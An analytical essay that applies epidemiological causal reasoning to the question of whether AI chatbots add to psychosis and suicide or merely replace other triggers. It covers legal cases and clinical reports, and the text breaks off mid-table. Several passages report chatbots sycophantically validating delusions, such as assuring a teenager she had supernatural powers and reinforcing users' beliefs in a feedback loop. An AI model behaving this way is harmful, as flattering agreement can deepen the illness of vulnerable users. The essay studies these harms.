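# Harmful chatbot conversations: a distinct cause of harm, or a substitutable trigger in vulnerable people?

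## What it would mean for a chatbot to be only a trigger

Some people have become delusional or suicidal during long exchanges with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people disagree sharply about what the chatbots contributed. On one view, these people were already vulnerable, and an online forum, a book or a private obsession would have set off the same episode. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, took roughly that position in August 2025 when he called "AI psychosis" a "manifestation or outlet for pre-existing problems" (Business Insider, 2025). A psychiatrist quoted in the same article, who had seen such patients, said instead that some had turned to the chatbot at the wrong time and that it "supercharged some of their vulnerabilities". Others go further and suspect that chatbots cause episodes that would otherwise never have happened.

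One of the two kinds of harm at issue is psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Its main signs are delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, and hallucinations, which are perceptions without an outside stimulus. A psychotic episode is a period of such symptoms, sometimes with disorganised thinking or behaviour. It may pass or be the start of a long illness such as schizophrenia. Psychotic disorders affect about 1% of people during their lives and most often begin at around age 20, according to *The Translational Future of Stress Neurobiology and Psychosis Vulnerability*.

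In the chatbot cases, delusions are the main symptom and hallucinations are rare. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) lists the recurring themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth about reality, a conscious or even godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes the chatbot shares. The paper uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. The term is a description, not a diagnosis, and it leaves the cause open.

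The other harm is suicidal behaviour, from planning to attempts and deaths. Press reports describe people who attempted or died by suicide after a chatbot apparently encouraged them. A suicidal crisis need not involve a delusion. Most of the reasoning about causes applies to each harm separately, so the answer for one may not hold for the other.

The word "trigger" implies what psychiatrists now call the stress-vulnerability model, which Zubin and Spring (1977) proposed in *Vulnerability*, at first as an account of schizophrenia. They argued that everybody meets crises, but a crisis turns into an episode only when the stress exceeds what that person can tolerate, and more vulnerable people tolerate less. They saw vulnerability as a lasting trait and the episode as a passing state. They also defined vulnerability statistically, as the probability that a person will have an episode of psychiatric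 disorder (quoted in *Using Crisis Theory in Dealing With Severe Mental Illness*). Clinicians have since extended the model to other disorders, and "vulnerability" now covers anything that raises the prior chance of an episode, such as family history, earlier illness, drug use or lack of sleep.

Stressful events tend to precede psychosis. *Threatening Life Events and Difficulties and Psychotic Disorder* cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which recent life events were about three times as common among people with psychosis as among controls (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 2.15 to 4.75). Many of those studies were small, and the figure has two weaknesses that also matter for chatbots. The first is that people who have been ill search their memories for an explanation, so they may report more events. The second is reverse causation, in which a developing illness brings on events,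 as when someone loses a job because they have begun to behave strangely. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider reverse causation just as plausible for chatbots, since a person who is already becoming unwell may turn to heavy use, which then makes the illness worse.

The model alone cannot settle the dispute. About 40% of people go through a major stressful event in any year, as *Stress, Environment and Early Psychosis* points out, and very few of them develop psychosis. For someone with a very low threshold, many events might be enough to trigger it, and the chatbot may have come first. But a person with a low threshold can still meet no other sufficient stressor while they are at risk, so a trigger that harms only vulnerable people is not necessarily substitutable.

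### Four types of user

Epidemiologists define a causal effect by comparing the same people under two conditions. Suppose Y₁ is what happens to a user in a world with chatbots, and Y₀ is what happens to the same user in a world without them, where 1 means an episode and 0 means none. Chatbots have a causal effect on that person if Y₁ and Y₀ differ. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) sets out this definition. Each person lives in only one of the two worlds, so even a detailed case history usually cannot show what would have happened in the other.

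How much harm a chatbot causes also depends on what it is compared with. The substitution view compares it with a world that has no chatbots but still has forums, search engines, books and other people, which would supposedly have taken the chatbot's place. A company deciding how to train its next model would compare its chatbot with a less agreeable one. The same chatbot could be no more harmful than a forum but considerably more harmful than a less agreeable chatbot.

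There are two possible outcomes in each world, so every user belongs to one of four types. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins named these types in 1986, and *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) restates their terms.

| Type of user | Episode with chatbots | Episode without chatbots | Name in epidemiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way | Yes | Yes | Doomed |
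| Harmed only with the chatbot | Yes | No | Causative |
| Harmed only without it | No | Yes | Preventive |
| Harmed in neither case | No | No | Immune |

It may seem odd to include people whom a chatbot protects. But a late-night conversation might steady a lonely person through a bad week, or persuade someone to ring a doctor, and the sum is wrong if it leaves them out. Episodes in the world with chatbots come from the users harmed either way plus those harmed only with the chatbot. Episodes in the world without chatbots come from the users harmed either way plus those harmed only without it. Subtract one total from the other and the people harmed either way cancel out:

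excess cases = (users harmed only with the chatbot) − (users harmed only without it)

Researchers sometimes assume that an exposure never protects anybody (monotonicity). The excess then equals the number of people who would be harmed only if they used the chatbot. Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a product that millions of people use for emotional support, since the chatbot may protect some of them.

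The substitution view is that the users whose episodes involve a chatbot would have been ill within some stated period even without it. This is a much stronger claim than saying they were vulnerable. A chatbot is a distinct causal risk if it adds episodes to these people's lives or makes their episodes worse.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and follows 100,000 chatbot users for three years. Without chatbots, 30 of them would have had an episode. With chatbots, there are 20 episodes in which the delusion or crisis developed during long chatbot conversations. Here are three ways that could happen.

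| | Pure substitution | Added harm | Harm and protection in balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Harmed only with the chatbot | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmed only without it | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Harmed in neither case | 99,970 | 99,964 | 99,964 |
| Episodes that occur | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Episodes that feature a chatbot | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Excess cases | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Under pure substitution, 30 episodes occur, the same number as without chatbots. In 20 of them, the chatbot triggered an episode that a forum or a family quarrel would otherwise have triggered. Under added harm, 36 episodes occur, and six of those people would have stayed well without chatbots. Where harm and protection balance, 30 episodes occur again, but not in the same 30 people, because six users fell ill as a result of using the chatbot and six others stayed well as a result of using it.

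A journalist or a hospital that searched for chatbot-related episodes would find 20 in either column, so the count of such cases does not show which column is true. Knowing how many people use chatbots intensively without harm would not help much either, because it would only give a rate, 20 in 100,000, although Au Yeung and colleagues rightly complain that those figures are missing. To decide between substitution and added harm, we would need to know the 30, which is counterfactual and cannot be observed.

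Researchers have to estimate that number from other people. In *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (2009), Greenland and Robins explain that this requires an unexposed group whose rate of illness matches the rate the exposed group would have had without the exposure. If the groups differed from the start, the comparison mixes that difference with the effect of the exposure, which epidemiologists call confounding. People who talk to a chatbot at three in the morning probably sleep worse and more often live alone than people who do not, and they might have had 36 episodes in 100,000 even without a chatbot.

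Even a perfect comparison group would reveal the six excess cases under added harm but could not distinguish pure substitution from a balance of harm and protection, because both produce 30 episodes against an expected 30. The difference matters to the six people who fell ill, and to any designer who might keep the protection and remove the harm. It is also easy to miss, because prevented crises don't appear in case reports.

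In the added-harm column, 14 of the 20 chatbot episodes would have happened anyway. A sceptic who examined a few of the 20 would quite likely find a patient with a long psychiatric history and several earlier crises. The sceptic could be right that this patient would have had an episode anyway, but wrong to conclude that chatbots added no harm overall.

### Causes that work together

Real episodes have several contributors, whereas the discussion so far has treated the chatbot as a single factor that is either present or absent. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of how several factors combine to cause disease. Each factor is a component cause, and a complete set that produces the disease is a sufficient cause. Textbooks often draw each set as a pie, with the component causes as slices. No component is enough by itself, and a set must have all its components to produce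 the disease, but different sets can produce the same disease. *Educational note* gives the example of heart attacks. In a younger woman the set may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while in an older man other factors may complete it.

Olisaeloka and colleagues retell a case in which several factors may have combined. A 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. She had spent long periods with a chatbot, which reassured her that she was not crazy. She had also slept too little and was taking prescription stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. If her illness required all three, then each was fully a cause, and it makes no sense to ask which was the real one. A single case cannot show whether it did.

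The shares of harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Asbestos and smoking together produce some lung cancers that neither would have produced alone, and those cancers count in full towards each cause's share. Likewise, evidence that sleep loss or a family history contributed to an episode does not show that the chatbot contributed less.

In this model, a person's chatbot episode is substitutable if that person would also have completed another pie, one without a chatbot slice, before the period ended. Gatto and Campbell call such causes redundant, and their arithmetic shows that redundancy is more common when the pies share a factor. Suppose the exposure needs one partner to cause disease, a rival pie needs two different factors, and each of these three factors is present in 40% of people. Then 6.4% of exposed people (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) will complete both pies. If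 the exposure's partner also belongs to the rival pie, which then needs only one other factor, the figure rises to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). As a share of the people whom the exposure can harm at all, redundancy rises from 16% to 40%.

Substitution is more likely for chatbots if the same predisposition that makes a person vulnerable to a chatbot also makes them vulnerable to forums, books and obsessions, and if those other triggers are common. It is less likely if chatbots work through something the other triggers lack. The usual candidates are sycophancy, personalization and persistent availability. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says, whether or not it is true. Personalization means tailoring replies to a user based on their data, stored memory or the conversation so far. Persistent availability means the chatbot can continue at any hour and for any length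 of time.

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, single out a similar set of features (continuous feedback, emotional mirroring and constant access) as what generative AI adds to the older vulnerability models, though they are careful to make no causal claim. A chatbot might also supply more than one contributing cause. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) notes that constant availability can disturb sleep, and lost sleep is itself a risk factor for psychosis. A gripping forum can also keep people awake, so the question is one of degree.

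### Episodes that come sooner

A trigger can bring an episode forward, meaning that the episode happens sooner than it would have but the long-run total doesn't change. Such an episode can count as extra in March but no longer count as extra by December. Researchers who study suicide and the media have a way to test for this, but the idea was used earlier in psychiatry.

Brown, Harris and Peto (1973), in *Life events and psychiatric disorders Part 2*, distinguished two ways a life event can bring on an illness. It can trigger an illness that would probably have come soon anyway, or it can have a formative effect, bringing the illness on much earlier or causing it altogether. By their method, life events had a triggering effect in schizophrenia and a formative effect in depression. This is some reason to expect a chatbot's effect to differ between psychosis and suicidal crises, in which depression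 is common. It is weak evidence about chatbots, though, because a months-long conversation is a different sort of event from a bereavement and many of the reported delusions may be unrelated to schizophrenia.

Much hangs on "before long". Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, replaced the phrase with a fixed period and sorted the cases that occur among exposed people within it:

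- A₀ is the number of cases whose timing the exposure did not affect.
- A₁ is the number that the exposure brought forward, but that would still have occurred before the period ended.
- A₂ is the number that would not have occurred by the end of the period.

The excess fraction is A₂ divided by all the cases. The etiologic fraction is (A₁ + A₂) divided by all the cases, the share of cases in which the exposure played any causal part. The excess fraction is never larger than the etiologic fraction, and it can be far smaller.

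Their main example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six in the last five years. Suppose the radiation made every case occur five years early. Without it, only the six late cases would have fallen outside the 20 years, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. But the radiation contributed to all 24 cases, so the etiologic fraction is 100%. Suppose instead that the radiation produced cancerous mutations in six soldiers and had no effect on the other 18 cases. Both fractions are then 25%.

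A perfect comparison group would show 18 expected cases under either explanation, and a larger study would only show the same thing more precisely. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing how radiation causes leukaemia. Greenland and Robins recognised how this could affect court decisions. If the law compensates people only when the exposure more likely than not caused their disease, a judge who relied on the excess fraction would deny compensation to all 24 soldiers, even if the radiation had taken five healthy years from each of them.

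The same effect appears among the 100,000 users. Suppose the 30 episodes that would have occurred without chatbots were spread evenly over three years, ten in each. Now suppose chatbots bring the ten due in the second year forward to the first and the ten due in the third year forward to the second, but don't affect anyone who would have fallen ill after that. The running total would be 20 instead of ten after one year, 30 instead of 20 after two, and 30 either way after three. A correct count would therefore find ten excess episodes after one or two years and none after three.

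The statement that something else would have set off the same episode is not definitely true or false until it includes a time limit. It claims much more if the limit is a month than if it is a lifetime. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of nineteenth-century rabies, which killed all its victims but caused no excess deaths over a 120-year follow-up, because everyone would have been dead by then anyway. The etiologic fraction has the opposite fault, because it counts an illness that came ten seconds early the same as one that came 70 years early. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the healthy time lost, or the years of life lost when the outcome is death. In the invented example, 20 people each lost a year of health, or 20 years in total, although their group had no excess cases at the three-year mark.

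The distinction also separates two ideas that people tend to confuse when they say "just a trigger". If the illness led to the chatbot use and the use then changed nothing, the case belongs in A₀, and removing the chatbot would not have changed when the person fell ill. If the chatbot set off the episode but a quarrel would have done so four months later, the case belongs in A₁, and removing the chatbot would have delayed the episode by four months. Both cases count as zero in the excess, but a family or a doctor would not regard them as the same.

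All of these counts treat an episode as something that either happens or does not, so they leave out severity. A chatbot may act as an amplifier, an exposure that makes an existing or emerging illness more severe or longer. If it turned a three-week episode into a six-month one, the number of episodes and their starting dates would stay the same. Greenland and Robins mention this gap and suggest studying how long people take to reach different degrees of severity. The four types can also be applied to a stricter outcome, such as an episode that leads to hospital or lasts longer than three months. A user who would have had at least a mild episode either way can then be classified as someone who has a severe episode only with the chatbot.

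## The case that chatbots only replace other triggers

Few people who defend the substitution view say how soon another trigger would have come, and several defend something weaker than pure substitution. David Sacks came closest to the pure form. In the All-In Podcast's *AI Psychosis, America’s Broken Social Fabric, Trump Takes Over DC Police* (August 2025), he spoke of an outlet for pre-existing problems, which he called probably "relatively benign", and blamed the country's worsening mental health on the pandemic lockdowns, which came before ChatGPT. He cited the psychiatrist John Torous, who had told *Time* magazine he doubted that a chatbot by itself would induce psychosis in someone with no genetic, social or other risk factors.

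Sacks concluded more from that remark than it supports. The remark also applies to a woman with a family history of psychosis who would have stayed well without the chatbot, and she is an excess case.

Sacks's co-host David Friedberg had just taken the other side, although he began with a story that supports the substitution view. In 1996 a student in the dormitory room next to his became so absorbed in AOL's instant messenger that she failed out of college. But Friedberg said she had to find people to talk to, whereas a chatbot offers endless conversation. He said a long exchange with a chatbot can drift away from reality with no other person there to notice, and that he knew people who had broken down this way.

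The blogger Andy Masley gives the fullest written version of this view in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (2025). He thinks the problem starts when people become interested in mysticism or conspiracy theories, often because an episode has already begun, and that they then take this interest to a chatbot. Without ChatGPT, he argues, they "would have probably just used Google and found similar material", along with communities to encourage them.

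Two other sceptics concede more to the view that chatbots are a distinct cause of harm. The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Michael Halassa, in *AI Psychosis?*, objects to headlines that cast chatbots as predators. He compares them to private journals and online forums, which have long helped vulnerable people elaborate strange ideas. But he calls chatbots "super amplifiers" because they will develop almost any line of thought, whereas a journal only records ideas and a forum sometimes challenges them. If he is right, a chatbot could make an episode worse than a journal would have, so it would not simply be replacing another trigger. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* likewise grants that a chatbot can make a crisis worse, but argues that suicide is too poorly understood for anyone to say that a chatbot caused a death.

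### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also used this view to defend itself against a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued the company. OpenAI answered in November that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot that he had risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he started using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about flattery and safety, The Decoder reported.

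Earlier suicidal thoughts are strong evidence of vulnerability but weak evidence that a death would have happened anyway. Nock and colleagues surveyed nearly 85,000 adults in 17 countries for *Cross-national prevalence and risk factors for suicidal ideation, plans and attempts* (2008). About 29% of those who had ever seriously considered suicide had attempted it. The survey could not include people who had died, but deaths are far rarer than attempts, so including them would not change that percentage much. The 100 referrals are not conclusive either, because the effect of the conversations also depends on everything else in them.

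By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, and a central question in them is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Florida filed its own suit in June, and eight state attorneys general filed theirs in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

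### What a billion users would lead one to expect

Masley's main argument is arithmetic. He starts from a study in which 25–39% of patients with schizophrenia, and 15–22% of those with mania or bipolar disorder, had religious delusions. About 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder, so somewhere between 12 and 18 million people are especially prone to such delusions. Masley takes the higher figure:

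8 billion people ÷ 18 million = 444, or about 1 person in 444

1 billion weekly chatbot users ÷ 444 = about 2.25 million prone users

He then assumes, from a news report, that 10,000 people have come to believe a chatbot is God. That is one user in 100,000, or one for every 225 users who were already prone to religious delusions. He admits that the data are "very flimsy", but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The lower estimate of 12 million would still give 1.5 million prone users.

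A bigger problem is that the sum counts everyone who is prone at a given moment, including many who have been ill for years, whereas the alarming reports are mostly about new episodes. A yearly rate of new illness is a better match. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from many countries and found about 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a billion users would develop about 266,000 new psychotic disorders a year even if chatbots caused none of them, so Masley's argument still holds after the correction. The true figure could be higher, because psychosis most often begins in young adulthood and chatbot users are probably younger than average.

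The same calculation applies to suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or 9 per 100,000. If chatbot users died by suicide at that rate, there would be 90,000 suicides among them each year, or roughly 250 a day.

| | Rate used | Expected among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Prone to religious delusions | 1 in 444 | 2.25 million at any time |
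| New psychotic disorders | 26.6 per 100,000 a year | 266,000 a year |
| Suicides | 9 per 100,000 a year | 90,000 a year |

A billion is a reasonable assumption. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and at the same rate about 81,000 of them would die by suicide in a year. Many would presumably have talked to the chatbot about their despair, because people talk about what is on their minds. One would therefore expect a few dozen lawsuits, or even a few thousand distressing transcripts, from a chatbot that had no effect on anybody.

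Such cases would also be expected if chatbots were harmful. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 5%, another 4,500 people would die every year, and the base-rate argument would sound as convincing as it does now. If they lowered the rate by 5%, 4,500 fewer people would die every year, and newspapers would still have many terrible transcripts to print. Masley has in effect offered a rough guess at the number of episodes expected without chatbots, which was 30 in the invented example of 100,000 users. To find out whether the total rose, he would also need a count of the episodes that actually occurred, which his figure of 10,000 believers does not provide.

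Reports of "spiritual delusions" about AI multiplied in April and May 2025. He points out that ChatGPT's user base roughly doubled at about that time, which would double the number of prone users too. That is a fair argument against reading the reports as an epidemic. But user growth was not the only change that spring. OpenAI also released an unusually agreeable update of GPT-4o in late April and withdrew it within days.

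### Old illness, new content

Psychiatrists have long known that delusions borrow from the technology of the day. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was controlling his mind with an "air loom", a machine that used gases and magnetism. The Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk gave such devices their usual name in *On the Origin of the "Influencing Machine" in Schizophrenia* (1919). His patients described boxes, cranks, wires and batteries, and pictures projected as if by a magic lantern. Tausk noticed that patients drew on whatever technical knowledge they had, and that belief in the machine often came late in the illness, as a way to explain why their thoughts or bodies already felt strange.

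On this account, people become ill first and then draw on their culture to explain what they are experiencing. After the film *The Truman Show* (1998), whose hero discovers that his whole life is a television programme, some patients came to believe the same of their own lives. Joel Gold and Ian Gold described several in *The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012). Few people would conclude that the film caused their psychosis. Masley gives the similar example of a woman with a religious delusion about Monster Energy, a drink that has sold some 22 billion cans.

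*Psychopathology of schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) from 1881 to 2000* (Skodlar et al., 2008) examined the files of 120 patients admitted over that period. Delusions of outside influence and control with technical themes became much more common after radio and television spread through Slovenia. On the substitution view, a patient who thinks ChatGPT is sending him messages in 2026 would have thought the same of his radio in 1950.

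That may be true of him. But a sample of 120 files can show only what patients believed, not how many people fell ill, which is the point in dispute. A hospital might admit 200 deluded patients in a year without chatbots. If it later admits 200 in a year, including 30 with delusions about a chatbot, only the content of the delusions has changed. If it admits 230, including the same 30, the number of patients has risen too. A researcher who read only a sample of the files would find much the same mixture of delusions in either case.

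Social surroundings, and not only biology, may affect how many people develop psychosis as well as what they believe when they do. Jongsma and colleagues found that new psychotic disorders were about 1.75 times as common in ethnic minorities as in majority populations. Researchers disagree about why, but many suspect social causes such as discrimination and isolation.

The comparison with older machines is also limited because the air loom was imaginary and the radio wasn't talking to anyone in particular. A patient who heard secret messages in a broadcast had to supply them himself, but a chatbot answers the user and sometimes tells him that the secret messages are real. Halassa also notes this difference, and it is hard to see how the history of radios and films could show how the difference affects the number of cases.

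### People who are already unwell

A third reason for doubt is that illness may lead people to chatbots. Techdirt observes that people in distress often turn to chatbots for connection, answers and somewhere safe to vent. Halassa suggests, without claiming to have data, that chatbots may especially attract people with magical beliefs, because chatbots don't scoff, and lonely people, because they are always available. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, a quarter of whom had used a chatbot for mental health support.

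Aquilina's paper reports one such case and shows how many other explanations there can be for a single patient's illness. A 13-year-old girl in London came to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, shifting confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a mild fever and a fast pulse, spoke rapidly, had delusions of grandeur, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot going back three months. It had assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

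The girl also had a family history of mood disorder and had been anxious and depressed, with suicidal thoughts. She was lonely and under pressure at school, other children had bullied her, and she had suffered romantic rejections. She probably had a virus, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Extensive tests found no underlying physical disease. Her mania cleared over three weeks of treatment at home. A depressive episode followed about two months after she first came to hospital, and she was diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

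This case could support a good argument for substitution. Bipolar disorder often begins in adolescence, and mania makes people sleep less, talk more and feel that they have special powers, so the thousands of messages might have been an early symptom. The later depression also looks like part of an illness that would have developed anyway. But the girl recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, which she called "a replacement friend", and lost sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it. Aquilina concluded that access to chatbots, in combination with other risk factors, is an emerging risk for triggering or prolonging serious mental illness. That conclusion is reasonable, but the case cannot show whether or when the episode would have happened without the chatbot.

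Public opinion probably tilts against chatbots in cases like hers because a chatbot leaves a complete, dated transcript. Her parents could read it, but there is no such record of the bullying or of a virus. Halassa adds that news coverage may encourage people to see themselves as victims of AI, since that can be easier to accept than an underlying illness. Both effects would inflate the number of episodes that people attribute to chatbots without changing the number that occur.

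Masley goes further and argues that the effort required is itself a sign of illness. He found it hard to get ChatGPT to say that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and he thinks anyone who works to make a chatbot agree with them and then treats it as an authority has already lost touch with reality. His argument depends heavily on which model people use and for how long. A few replies in which ChatGPT disagreed with a healthy blogger are poor evidence of what happens in the third month of nightly conversations.

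Ill people seek out chatbots, and this reverse causation may explain why heavy users are more often unwell. It does not show whether their illness would have run the same course without the chatbot. People with chest pain seek out hospitals, for example, and hospitals still make some of them better and some worse.

The point matters even more for suicide, which Techdirt argues is hard to predict. It cites a literature review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any intent in the preceding week or month. It also retells the story of Marisa Russello, who was under stress but not suicidal when she went to the cinema with her husband, and who attempted suicide that night. Techdirt argues that if experts can't predict such crises, nobody can claim that a death would not have happened without the chatbot.

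But nobody can claim that it would have happened, either. Doctors cannot predict which smokers will get lung cancer, yet they know that smoking causes it. Russello's story may even count against substitution, because someone interrupted her attempt and she was alive to talk about it nine years later. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had survived self-harm. Up to about 2% died by suicide within a year, and somewhat more than 5% had done so after nine years or longer. Many of these people had not meant to die and many received treatment, so they are not fully comparable to people in a crisis with a chatbot. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that a person who survives one crisis will soon die in another. If a chatbot's replies affect whether someone survives a few dangerous hours, that effect may last.

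### Worse company than a chatbot

The most hopeful argument for the substitution view is that the alternatives to chatbots are often worse. Without a chatbot, a lonely person with suicidal thoughts may find a forum where strangers encourage suicide. In 2021 *The New York Times* identified 45 people who had died by suicide after spending time on one such site. A person with grandiose ideas can also find encouragement elsewhere. Masley found a 20-minute YouTube video, with 100,000 views, that repeatedly tells the listener they are a god. If chatbots draw people away from such sources, they could reduce the total number of episodes even if they cause some.

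There is reasonable evidence that a chatbot can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Because the assignment was random, the chatbot probably caused most of that difference, although some of it may have arisen because people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing.

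However, Therabot differs greatly from an ordinary chatbot. Its makers trained it on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose, and staff monitored the exchanges, stepping in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial also excluded people with psychosis, mania or active suicidal intent, the people at issue here. The trial is good evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can relieve depression, but it provides little evidence about how an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot affects someone who is becoming manic.

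An older survey comes closer to ordinary use but is much weaker as evidence. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika, a companion chatbot, for at least a month. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students answered in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when Replika ran on far simpler technology. The study had no comparison group. Most people who found the chatbot useless or upsetting would have quit within the month, and anyone who had died could not answer. Even so, 30 unprompted reports make it hard to argue that chatbots never protect anyone.

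Neither study shows that chatbots displace anything worse. Both compare chatbot use with a waiting list or with nothing, but the argument requires a comparison with the forum or video the user would otherwise have found. None of the sceptics offers data on whether people who take up chatbots spend less time on such forums and videos. Some may use both, and bring what they read on a forum to a chatbot that agrees with it.

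Even if chatbots did lower the total number of episodes, that would not make the episodes they caused substitutable. The people harmed could be different from the people protected, as in the invented example where harm and protection balance.

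## The case that chatbots add to or worsen the harm

People who reject the substitution view often conflate the claim that chatbots cause episodes in people who would otherwise have stayed well with the claim that they worsen an illness that has already begun or is just beginning. Clinicians more often make the second claim. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, described 12 patients who needed hospital care for psychosis after obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, including earlier mental illness, drug use, pregnancy and infection. He said in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but is "accelerating and intensifying the severity".

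Those words cover more than one kind of harm. A chatbot that intensifies an episode is an amplifier, while one that accelerates it may be bringing it forward. Either way, the patients would have avoided this harm without the chatbot, at least for a time. Sakata therefore does not hold the substitution view, even if the phrase "isn't causing psychosis" suggests it.

### A partner in the delusion

In August 2023, before the reported cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He pointed out that writing to a chatbot feels like writing to a person, even though the user knows it isn't one, and suspected that this contradiction could contribute to delusions. Users also can't see how a chatbot arrives at its replies, so they could come up with paranoid explanations. He had no patients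 to report, so he made up examples, such as someone who stays up all night with a chatbot working out how to save the planet. The article *Chatbots and delusions* later acknowledged that the concern was then "merely based on speculation".

The press then reported real cases, and Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis*, called the hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient". Østergaard deserves some credit for making the prediction before these reports. But the substitution view predicts the same cases. If delusions take their content from current technology, some patients were bound to have delusions about chatbots once hundreds of millions of people were using them.

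Later writers emphasize the chatbot's agreement more than its realism. A team at King's College London examined 17 reported cases, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. The team's paper, *Delusions by design* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), warns that chatbots may validate grandiose or persecutory ideas. It calls a gradual loss of confidence in what other people accept as real "epistemic drift". The conversations typically start with everyday tasks and move on to personal or philosophical questions.

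*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to shared psychosis. In the classic form of *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), one person has a psychotic illness and passes a delusion to somebody close, often a relative who depends on them. According to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the second person's delusions usually disappear when the two are apart.

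Separation is informative because it removes the partner's influence but leaves the person's genes and history unchanged. Doctors reason the same way when they stop a drug to see whether a side effect clears, and occasionally restart it to see whether the effect returns. If the delusion fades after separation, the partner was probably helping to sustain it, but may not have started it. If the delusion persists, the partner may still have started it, because a delusion can continue after its original cause is gone.

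In the supposed loop with a chatbot, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot tends to support it, because its training rewarded agreeable answers and each reply also depends on the conversation so far. The user becomes surer and writes something stronger, which shapes the next reply. Meanwhile, the user may see less of the friends who would have objected. Dohnány and colleagues reproduced such a loop in a simulation, although a second chatbot played the user, and they call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Two of them also work as psychiatrists and report similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

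The comparison to shared psychosis leaves open whether the user or the chatbot corresponds to the person who was ill first. Hudon and Stip describe the AI as a passive partner that reinforces the user's own delusions. If so, the user is the one with the original illness, and taking the chatbot away might calm the delusion but should not cure it. If the chatbot instead corresponds to the person who passes the delusion on, an otherwise healthy user should recover once the conversations stop. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, think the comparison is figurative at best, because a chatbot isn't insane and so has no psychosis to transmit. They also note that the current diagnostic manuals no longer list shared psychosis as a separate disorder. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the loop, which requires only that the chatbot's replies strengthen the user's belief.

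### Four roles for a chatbot

Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and John Torous, the psychiatrist whom Sacks cited, both of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, wrote *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (2026) with Spencer Roux, who contributed a patient's perspective. The paper proposes sorting cases by which of four roles the chatbot played. The roles have different implications for how many episodes occur and how severe they are.

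| Role | What the chatbot does | More episodes? | Greater severity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person | Yes, unless something else would have set them off within the period | Not implied |
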